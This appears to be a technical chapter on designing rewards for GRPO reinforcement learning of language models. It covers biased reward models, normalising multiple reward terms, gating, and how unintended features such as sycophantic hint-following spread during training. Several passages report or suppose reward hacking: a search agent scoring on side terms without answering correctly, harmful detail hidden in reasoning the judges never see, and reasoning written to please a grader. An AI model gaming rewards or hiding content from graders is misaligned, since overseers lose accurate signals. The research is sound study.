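A paragraph that is too short or too long gets 0, and one that contains anything other than safety analysis gets −1. Nine sentences of empty warnings could therefore earn full marks on a long but harmless question. The term is named for risk awareness, but much of what it rewards is length, which a program could measure.

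The researchers defined what counts as good, the dataset makers decided which prompts were harmful, and a copy of the model from before training judged the outputs. In the last round of training, the judge rated 78% of paragraphs adequate for a small DeepSeek model, 39% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 22% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Because each model had its own judge, these figures can't show whether the Qwen judges were stricter, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues think, or the Qwen models' paragraphs were worse.

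The test results are more convincing because they come from a separate classifier, which examined the reasoning as well as the response. The success rate of attacks from the WildJailbreak set against the larger Qwen model fell from 62.3% before training to 7.4% after. The model also became somewhat less useful. It answered 90.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 99.2%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 63.0% to 60.3%.

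For the smaller Qwen model, the paper reports how each part of the recipe affected the success of attacks.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Supervised stage only | 36.1% |
| With the risk score alone | 34.4% |
| With the general score alone | 22.3% |
| With both scores | 15.8% |

The risk score did little alone but helped when combined with the general score. That fits the low share of paragraphs this model's judge rated adequate, although the supervised stage and the reward for refusals account for most of the improvement.

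### Leanings of reward models

A grader can also favour properties that its instructions don't mention. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, tested five reward models trained on preferences. Four were recent and among the strongest available, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Leaning | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
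| Length | Compare a wrong answer with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a wordier correct one of about 477 | The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them |
| Overconfidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases |
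| Answer order | Move the correct answer to a different place in the list | Results varied by 2% to 28% with position |
| Model-specific style | Compare scores with how typical a text is of each of ten language models | Correlations averaged about 0.1, with individual ones of 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction |

The newer models' bias toward short answers contradicts the common assumption that graders favor long ones. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected, so that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. A developer using a grader therefore has to measure the direction of that grader's bias, for instance by regressing its scores on features of the text.

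The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result. The overconfidence result matters for rewards that encourage a model to admit uncertainty, because adding a reward model with this bias would push the policy the other way.

The evidence on style is harder to interpret. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under the others. A positive correlation with reward could mean that the reward model favours a familiar style or that the language model writes better answers.

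Their correction works inside the reward model. Before it computes a score, a reward model represents the text as a vector $h$, a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average vector for concise correct answers from the average for verbose ones, then scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction $p$ associated with length. The correction removes that part of the vector:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

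Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component along $p$, and the model computes its score from $h'$. The same method works for hedging and answer order, with different pairs of texts.

GRPO compares different answers to the same prompt, so results on such answers are the most relevant to it. On mathematics questions with 64 answers each, the length correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The highest-scoring answer was then right 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. But average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

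The correction for sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right. The researchers think a simple correction can't fix the style bias either, because style is too entangled with content. The correction can also remove useful information. A separate test measured the correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) and whether the answer was correct. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

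Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy on these reward models, so their results show what a policy could exploit but not whether it would learn to do so. DeepSeek did encounter reward hacking, so it used R1's preference-based reward only late in training.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows how DeepSeek defined helpfulness for this reward. DeepSeek-V3 had to write its own answer to the prompt before comparing two others for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance and conciseness. DeepSeek trained the resulting reward model on texts of at most 8,192 tokens but used it to score texts of any length, so its scores for longer answers could have been wrong.

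### The argument that only the ranking matters

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* that GRPO makes a learned scorer's errors less important. They claim that the scorer still pushes the policy in a helpful direction if it ranks answers correctly, and that normalising within the group cancels biases that all the answers share.

The argument is right if the scorer's errors only shift or rescale all the scores in a group, or if the group has just two answers.

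In larger groups, the gaps between scores matter as well. Suppose four answers have true scores of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, but the learned scorer gives them 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

| Answer | True score | Advantage from true score | Learned score | Advantage from learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.70 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.2 | −0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.88 | 0.1 | −0.57 |
| D | 0 | −1.10 | 0 | −0.82 |

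The ranking is perfect, but training pushes down answer B, which is nearly as good as the best one.

Wrong gaps between rewards can also lead a model to learn the wrong behaviour in the long run. Suppose a developer wants a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer, but the learned scorer gives wrong answers only −1. The scorer still ranks all three outcomes correctly. With large groups, however, it lowers the threshold for guessing from a 75% chance of being right to 50%. The learned reward therefore favours guessing on questions where the model has a 60% chance of being right, although the intended reward favours abstaining.

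GRPO cancels biases that shift every score in a group equally, but not a scoring model's preference for length or confidence, because answers in a group differ in both. If two answers are equally good, neither should rank higher, but GRPO can turn a tiny difference in their scores into a full-sized update.

The scorer must also correctly rank the answers the policy produces late in training, which is demanding because those answers may look unlike anything in the scorer's own training data. Even on a fixed test, the five reward models averaged only 70.1% accuracy.

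Li and colleagues acknowledge some of this, warning that the policy will inherit the scorer's biases and that a larger model might find loopholes that a smaller one wouldn't. Their experiments don't test the ranking claim, because they never compare training on the learned scorer with training on the true reward. They trained Qwen models on adversarial prompts, using a scorer that rated politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.756, but the same scorer provided both the reward and the measurement, so a rise would be likely even if the scorer were wrong. Better evidence comes from three human annotators, who compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's answer in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%.

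### What the grader sees

A developer can also change a reward by changing which text the grader receives. When DeepSeek-V3 judged answers for R1's supervised training data, DeepSeek gave it the reference answer along with the question. The judge could then compare each answer with the reference instead of solving the problem itself.

Showing the grader less text can also help. In the sycophancy test, every reward model picked the correct answer when the user's message contained no suggestion. Removing such suggestions from the grader's copy of the prompt would avoid the sycophantic errors, at least where a suggestion is easy to separate from the question.

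In RAPO, the risk judge sees only the rollout's opening safety paragraph and the general judge sees only the final response, so neither score depends directly on the reasoning in between. A model could write harmful details in that reasoning and still earn the maximum score from both judges. The training reward would not detect this, but the researchers' evaluation would, because its classifier received the whole rollout.

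Showing a grader the model's full chain of thought (its written reasoning) would close that gap, but the policy could learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. The reasoning would then be less useful for finding out how the model reached its answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not show the chain of thought to its automated graders during reinforcement learning.

Training changes the reasoning even when the grader can't see it, because the reasoning tokens get the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. Reasoning that tends to come before well-graded answers becomes more likely, whether or not it is sound.

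## Adding several reward terms together

Most recipes score an answer on more than one thing and combine the scores in a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

Here $r_k$ is the answer's score on term $k$ and $w_k$ is that term's weight. R1-Zero's reward was a sum of this kind, with equal weights for accuracy and format. Under GRPO, style can matter just as much as correctness even when a developer gives correctness a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.05, presumably wanting style to matter a twentieth as much.

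### When a small bonus decides the update

Suppose four answers to a prompt are all correct, and one of them also earns a style bonus of 0.05.

| Group | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct answers, one with good style | 1.05, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One correct answer and three wrong ones | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One correct answer, one wrong answer with good style, two other wrong ones | 1, 0.05, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.50, −0.62, −0.62 |

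The stylish answer in the top row gets the same advantage as the only correct answer in the middle row. The bonus changes an answer's advantage by only 0.12 when correctness varies within the group, as in the bottom row, but by 2.31, about 20 times as much, when every answer is correct.

Such ties become more common as training succeeds. At a pass rate of 90%, two thirds of groups of four answers contain only correct ones, so style alone decides the update for most prompts. *DAPO* discards such groups, so the policy can't learn style from them. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives the stylish answer an advantage of 0.04 and the others −0.01, so style keeps its intended weight.

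*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes the general problem. In a sum, a term's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of term $k$ within the group and the terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between term $k$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \dots + w_K^2\sigma_K^2}}$$

If two uncorrelated reward terms have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, their correlations with the advantage are 0.97 and 0.24, so the update mostly depends on the term with the wider spread. A judge that scores nearly every answer between 0.7 and 0.8 therefore has little influence next to a correctness check that returns 0 or 1, unless the answers being compared have the same correctness score.

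### Normalising each term separately

*MO-GRPO* rescales each term before adding them up. With $K$ uncorrelated terms, each one then has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its original scale. A few months later, researchers at NVIDIA published a similar method, called GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each term within the group and apply the weights afterwards:

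$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

They then normalise these sums across the whole batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of reward terms. Without this step, some of their runs failed to converge.

Their main example has two answers per prompt and two terms that each pay 0 or 1.

| Total scores of the two answers | GRPO's advantages | GDPO's advantages, before the batch step |
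|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

The figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. With the population standard deviation, they would be ±1 and ±2. Either way, GRPO assigns the same advantage to an answer that satisfies both terms as to an answer that satisfies only one term, while GDPO assigns twice the advantage to the answer that satisfies both.

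*BalCapRL* (2026), which applies the idea to image captions, proves a more general version. GRPO adds the terms before normalising, so any two answers in a group with the same weighted sum get the same advantage, however they earned it. Normalising each term separately can give them different advantages. Suppose one answer is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the fourth is wrong and badly formatted. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 each. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.73 and the two well-formatted ones 0.42 each.

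GDPO favours the correct answer here only because correctness is rarer than good format in this group. If two answers were correct but badly formatted, and only one was wrong but well formatted, the wrong answer would get 0.73 and the correct ones 0.42 each. Normalising each reward separately gives more credit for whatever few answers in the group achieve, which may not be what the developer cares about most.

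Liu, Dong and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from some groups in which every total is the same. This holds for unequal weights and for some groups with three or more terms, but their example fails when the weights are equal. It has three answers, which score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The normalised scores on the two terms are exact opposites, so equal weights cancel them out and GDPO learns nothing from this group either.

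GDPO fixes the style example if the developer applies the weight of 0.05 after normalising. Correctness then contributes nothing in the group of four correct answers, and the stylish answer gets $0.05 \times 1.73 = 0.09$ before the batch step. If the developer leaves the 0.05 inside the style score, normalisation removes it, and style counts as much as correctness in every group where both vary.

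The batch step can bring part of the problem back. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that if a single term varies in only $M$ of a batch's $B$ groups, this step multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$, so they double if the term varies in a quarter of the groups. In the style example, if correctness still varied in a tenth of the groups and style varied in all of them, the stylish answer would have an advantage of about 0.27. The advantage would return to 1.73 only if correctness no longer varied in any group.

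Under GDPO, a reward term's influence depends on more than its weight. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) points out that a term contributes only in groups where its scores differ. Measured by the sum of squared advantages, a term that varies in a tenth of the groups supplies a tenth as much signal as one that varies in all of them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that positively correlated terms reinforce each other, so two equally weighted graders that reward nearly the same property act almost like one grader with twice the weight.

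*CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction for correlation but doesn't claim that it always improves on GDPO. Applying the correction at GDPO's batch step multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between terms.

### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu, Dong and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must request a program by name and supply the right parameters. They trained two Qwen models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt. The format term was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order. The correctness term ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the known calls. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, averaged over five runs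 for each trained model.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation made format fail completely, although it keeps scores of 0 and 1 distinct from scores of 0 and 2. The reason may be that correctness can differ by 6 points between answers and format by only 1, so correctness dominates a plain sum. When answers tie on correctness, the division scales format differences up to full strength. If this explanation is right, the same effect that lets a trivial style bonus take over was useful here.

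The ranges also complicate the comparison with GDPO, which in effect gives format a larger weight by putting both terms on the same scale. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute GDPO's advantage to the finer distinctions it makes between answers, but they didn't compare it with a GRPO run whose terms had equal ranges. Reweighting could explain some of the gain in format, though it is a less obvious explanation for the gain in accuracy.

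The mathematics experiment used two competing reward terms. One gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, with the share of answers over the token limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
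| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.7% (63.1%) | 51.8% (4.0%) | 55.0% (2.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 68.0% (54.2%) | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.9% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 71.8% (33.4%) | 70.6% (1.2%) | 70.9% (0.3%) |

GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO for all three models, but it was substantially more accurate only for the smallest. Part of that lead comes from instability in the GRPO run, whose correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps while its longest answers grew. The researchers report repeat runs only for tool calling, so differences of half a point here could easily be due to chance.

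For code, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 problems. One reward term was the share of tests passed, and another rewarded short answers, but only if they passed every test. Averaged over four benchmarks, the pass rate was 63.4% with GDPO and 60.9% with GRPO, and the share of over-long answers was about the same. When they added a third term for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, at 62.0% for GDPO and 61.9% for GRPO, but GDPO had fewer over-long answers (12.1% against 15.5%) and fewer programs with errors (12.8% against 14.2%).

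*Two is better than one* (2026) provides a cleaner test of whether to normalise reward terms before or after combining them. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two signals, one for clustering and format and one for the model's certainty in its own answers. The two versions differed only in when normalisation happened, and both produced advantages of about the same size. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0% when the terms were normalised separately and at 69.4% when only their sum was normalised.

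### Easy terms and gates

In the mathematics experiment, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. The policy learned to write short answers first because that is easier than writing correct ones. GDPO later recovered more of the lost correctness than the other method.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, giving length a smaller weight, and found that only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. They tested weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 points under either method, and not consistently in the expected direction.

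Under GRPO, if every answer in a group is wrong and only some are short, a length weight of 0.5 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. Under either method, the length term stops contributing once every answer fits the limit. A smaller weight may slow the policy's progress towards short answers, but it changes where training ends only if the correctness term favours long answers strongly enough, which requires groups in which the long answers are right more often than the short ones.

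A gate changes what the policy can earn instead of how much it earns. It pays one term only if another has reached a threshold:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is within the limit and correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The effect is easy to see in a group with one answer of each kind, trained with GRPO.

| Answer | Plain sum | Advantage | Gated sum | Advantage |
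|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.51 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

When the brevity reward is simply added to the correctness reward, a short wrong answer can score as well as a long correct one. Gating the brevity reward so that only correct answers receive it prevents the policy from making up for a wrong answer by keeping it short.

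Liu, Dong and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with this gate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AIME, correct | AIME, over the limit | Five benchmarks, correct | Five benchmarks, over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
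| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

The gate prevented most of the early fall in correctness. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME by 4.6 points but led to more over-long answers. It raised AIME accuracy with GRPO too, but average accuracy didn't change. The gate also made the weights more useful, since lowering the weight of the gated length term from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers, as a developer would expect.

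A small bonus can still decide ties when it is gated. In the group of four correct answers, the style bonus passes the gate, so the scores are still 1.05, 1, 1 and 1. Gating keeps the policy from sacrificing correctness for an easier term, and normalising each term separately preserves the effect of the weights when the main term ties. A recipe may need both, and gated GDPO was the most accurate version in the table.

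### A search agent that did better with a gate than with normalisation

Luv Verma had a very different experience with separate normalisation. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward had five terms:

- F1, the overlap in words between the model's answer and the known one.
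- Grounding, the overlap between the answer and the documents the model had found.
- A penalty for the number of searches.
- A penalty for repeating similar searches.
- A penalty for badly formed tool calls.

Verma began with a weighted sum of reward terms. At step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the known ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that the model had learned to earn reward from the other terms without answering correctly.

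His remedy was a gate that opens gradually:

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,\big(w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}\big)$$

where $F$ is the F1 score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped, and he built his best agent on this reward. His runs with parts of the reward removed include one without the gate, which did worse.

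He gives two reasons for using a gradual gate instead of a threshold. The better one is that a partly correct answer earns some credit for good searching, so scores differ within more groups. The other is that a gradual gate keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward.

The gate also removes the other penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after twenty repeated searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after one. For agents that operate websites, Verma therefore recommends leaving penalties for unsafe actions, invalid tool calls and loops outside the gate. He also warns that gating doesn't suit a task on which the model almost never succeeds, because the gated terms then almost never affect the reward.

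Verma then tried normalising each term separately, in four versions. He calls this method GDPO, the same name as NVIDIA's, but says it is his own. None of the four beat the gated sum. One crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory around step 213, and one had learned nothing by about step 250. He calls the fourth, the plain five-term version, a failure, but gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

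Verma attributes the failure partly to correlation between the reward terms, arguing that normalising them separately made them contradict each other. This could be true of correctness and search cost, if finding the answer takes more searches, but it can't be true of positively correlated reward terms, which reinforce each other.

Suppose one answer in a group is correct after three searches and three are wrong after one search each. If each reward term is normalised separately, correctness gives the correct answer 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, while search cost gives them −1.73 and 0.58. With equal weights, the terms cancel and the group provides no training signal. If a third term penalises the extra searches as redundant, the correct answer's total falls to −1.73, and training makes it less likely. Adding the raw rewards before normalising, with a penalty of 0.05 per search, would still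 give it +1.73.

This supports Verma's other explanation, that putting every term on the same scale dilutes correctness. A developer can counter the dilution by giving correctness a large weight after normalisation. The weight needed depends on how many other terms oppose correctness. NVIDIA's experiments had at most three terms, so the problem is milder there.

Verma's results are a reason to be careful with five normalised terms, but they are weak evidence against GDPO in general. The size of the gate's benefit is also uncertain, because two evaluations of his best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, a difference he hasn't resolved. Not everyone who trains search agents shares his conclusion, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that retrieves documents.

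### Crediting each term to its own part of the answer

Weighting, normalising and gating all give the whole rollout a single advantage. When a reward term concerns only one part of an answer, the other parts wrongly share the credit or blame. For example, Damani and colleagues' reward adds a score for the stated confidence to a score for the solution. A correct solution earns 0.99 with a stated confidence of 90%, but only 0.36 with a stated confidence of 20%. GRPO then gives the tokens of the first solution a higher advantage than those of the second, although both solutions are correct.

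*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev et al., 2026) instead gives each part of the output its own advantage. Tags separate the solution from the self-analysis and confidence that follow it. The correctness advantage applies only to the solution's tokens, and the confidence advantage applies only to the later block's tokens. The method averages the loss within each block, so a short statement of confidence has the same total weight as a long solution.

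Choosing a baseline for the later block is difficult. All the solutions in a group start from the same prompt, so their average score is a fair baseline for them. Each confidence statement follows a different solution, though, and its expected score depends on whether that solution was right. The method therefore compares confidence statements that follow correct solutions only with each other, and does the same for those that follow wrong solutions. The researchers call this an *outcome-conditioned baseline*.

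In the following group, the confidence score is the negative squared error. The advantages are differences from the baseline, without division by the standard deviation.

| Solution | Stated confidence | Score | Advantage, whole group's average | Advantage, same-outcome average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | −0.01 | 0.145 | 0.04 |
| Correct | 70% | −0.09 | 0.065 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 40% | −0.16 | −0.005 | 0.10 |
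| Wrong | 60% | −0.36 | −0.205 | −0.10 |

When the baseline is the whole group's average, a confidence of 70% gets a positive advantage just because it follows a correct solution, while the lower confidence of 40% after a wrong solution gets an advantage near zero. The outcome-conditioned baseline rewards the better confidence statement in each pair.

To check the outcome-conditioned baseline, Pavlenko and colleagues took solutions to 100 mathematics problems and had the model write the confidence block 32 times after each one. The average score over those attempts is close to the ideal baseline, but computing it throughout training would take far too much compute. The outcome-conditioned baseline came closer to this average than the group or batch average did, after both correct and wrong solutions. However, it needs groups large enough to contain several answers of each kind. If a group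 has only one wrong answer, that answer is its own baseline and gets an advantage of zero. Only the correct answers then train the model's stated confidence, and they all favour higher numbers.

The researchers trained three Qwen models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on 25,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy and calibration were about as good as with Damani and colleagues' reward, so the method's advantage is flexibility rather than better results. Damani and colleagues' reward uses the squared error because a logarithmic penalty can favour deliberately wrong answers. Pavlenko and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO could perform badly with such a penalty. Blockwise training removes the incentive to answer wrongly because the confidence score is never applied to the solution's tokens.

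The method works only if the developer can identify the tokens each term concerns. A confidence score can apply to just a tagged block, but a limit on total length or a judgement of tone applies to the whole answer, so the developer still has to weight or gate it against the other terms.

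## How a reward term comes to favour behaviour nobody intended

A judge scores the tone of a whole answer, and the advantage computed from that score also applies to the whole answer. Training makes every property of a high-scoring answer more likely, including properties that aren't in the judge's instructions. If friendly answers tend to contain exclamation marks, rewarding friendliness also trains the model to use exclamation marks. Exclamation marks are then a *proxy feature*, a property that a reward term favours although nobody meant to reward it.

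### How fast a feature spreads

Take one prompt, and let $f(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ over the policy's answers is then the feature's frequency. Suppose an update multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its advantage times a small step size $\eta$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta A(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta A}\big]$$

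Here $A(y)$ is the advantage the answer would get in a very large group, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before that division, with $\eta = 0.1$, an advantage of 1.73 makes an answer about 19% more probable, and one of −0.58 makes it about 6% less probable.

The feature's new frequency is $\mathbb{E}[f e^{\eta A}]/Z$. Subtracting the old frequency gives

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f e^{\eta A}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta A}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, e^{\eta A})}{Z}$$

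The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. For a small step, $e^{\eta A}$ is close to $1 + \eta A$, and $Z$ is close to 1 because advantages average to zero. To first order, then,

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, A) = \eta\,p(1-p)\big(\bar{A}_{\text{with}} - \bar{A}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

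where $p$ is the feature's current frequency and the two averages are the mean advantages of answers with and without it. A feature spreads if answers that have it score better on average, whatever the reason. It can't spread if no answer has it, and it spreads fastest, for a given gap, when half of them do.

Now suppose the reward is a weighted sum of terms with standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect a covariance, so under GRPO

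$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\Big(w_1\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_1) + \dots + w_K\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_K)\Big)$$

Each reward term adds its covariance with the feature, multiplied by the term's weight. Normalising the terms separately instead divides each covariance by that term's own standard deviation.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same relation for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, but cautions that the first-order formula no longer holds under strong optimisation. The exponential then gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few rare, very high-scoring answers can make a feature more common even if answers with it score worse on average.

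### An example with exclamation marks

Suppose a developer rewards correctness with a weight of 1 and a judge's verdict on friendliness with a weight of 0.5. Both scores are 0 or 1. One answer in five contains an exclamation mark, and punctuation is not a criterion in either term.

| Term | Weight | Average score with a mark | Average score without | Weighted gap | Weighted covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
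| Correctness | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.008 |
| Friendliness | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.032 |
| Sum | | | | +0.15 | +0.024 |

Each covariance is its gap times $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If correctness and friendliness are otherwise unrelated, the reward's standard deviation is 0.56, so the covariance with the advantage is 0.043. A step of 0.1 raises the frequency of exclamation marks from 20% to about 20.4%. With correctness as the only term, the frequency would fall slightly.

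An increase of 0.4 points is easy to miss, and training repeats it many times. But the increase eventually stops here. Each update multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. Training ends with only correct and friendly answers. In the original policy, 7.2% of answers were correct and friendly with an exclamation mark, and 16% were without one, but also correct and friendly. The final frequency of exclamation marks is therefore $7.2/23.2$, or 31%.

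Suppose instead that the judge itself slightly favours exclamation marks, scoring a friendly answer 1 with an exclamation mark and 0.98 without. Once nearly every answer is correct and friendly, that 0.02 difference determines most of GRPO's updates, as the small style bonus did, and the share of answers with exclamation marks rises towards 100%. A feature that only accompanies good answers can rise no further than its share among the best ones, at least in this idealised model, whereas a feature that directly raises the score can spread to every answer.

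The developer could subtract a penalty from answers with an exclamation mark. A penalty of 0.15 closes the gap exactly, so the first update leaves their frequency alone. Kept in place for the whole run, though, it would eliminate exclamation marks, because a correct and friendly answer would score 1.35 with one and 1.5 without. Shapira and colleagues work out the penalty that holds a feature at its original frequency. If training has reweighted answers by $e^{s r}$ in total, it is

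$$\lambda = \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_{\text{with}}}{m_{\text{without}}}$$

where $m_{\text{with}}$ and $m_{\text{without}}$ are the averages of $e^{s r}$ over the original policy's answers with and without the feature. They apply it only when it is positive. In the example, the right penalty shrinks from 0.15 at the start to 0.11 at $s = 4$ and 0.06 at $s = 10$. Shapira and colleagues proposed this for sycophancy and haven't tested it in training. A program can find every exclamation mark, but flattery needs another judge, and the policy may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes too.

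### Does it hold for real models?

Training doesn't adjust each answer's probability separately, because all answers depend on the same parameters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, avoid the idealised update by using the actual ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, $\omega(y) = \pi_{\text{new}}(y)/\pi(y)$. The change in the frequency of a feature $f$ is then exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, f)$.

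Biologists call this the Price equation. George Price introduced it in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues give the example of Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also developed floppy ears and curled tails within a few generations.

In their main experiment, the researchers gave a half-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, so agreeing with the hint earned nothing in itself. Separate runs used hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and another run used no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question. They repeated every condition with three seeds.

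The models were then tested on 512 questions whose hints were all wrong. The models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every hint. The hints had almost no effect on the other models.

The covariance between copying and reward explains why the model learns to copy some hints and not others. Copying a hint that is right half the time does better than guessing among four options, so copying is correlated with reward and becomes more common. A hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so copying it doesn't spread. The model had only 16 tokens per answer, which left little room to work out the arithmetic. A model that could solve the questions would have had less to gain from the hints.

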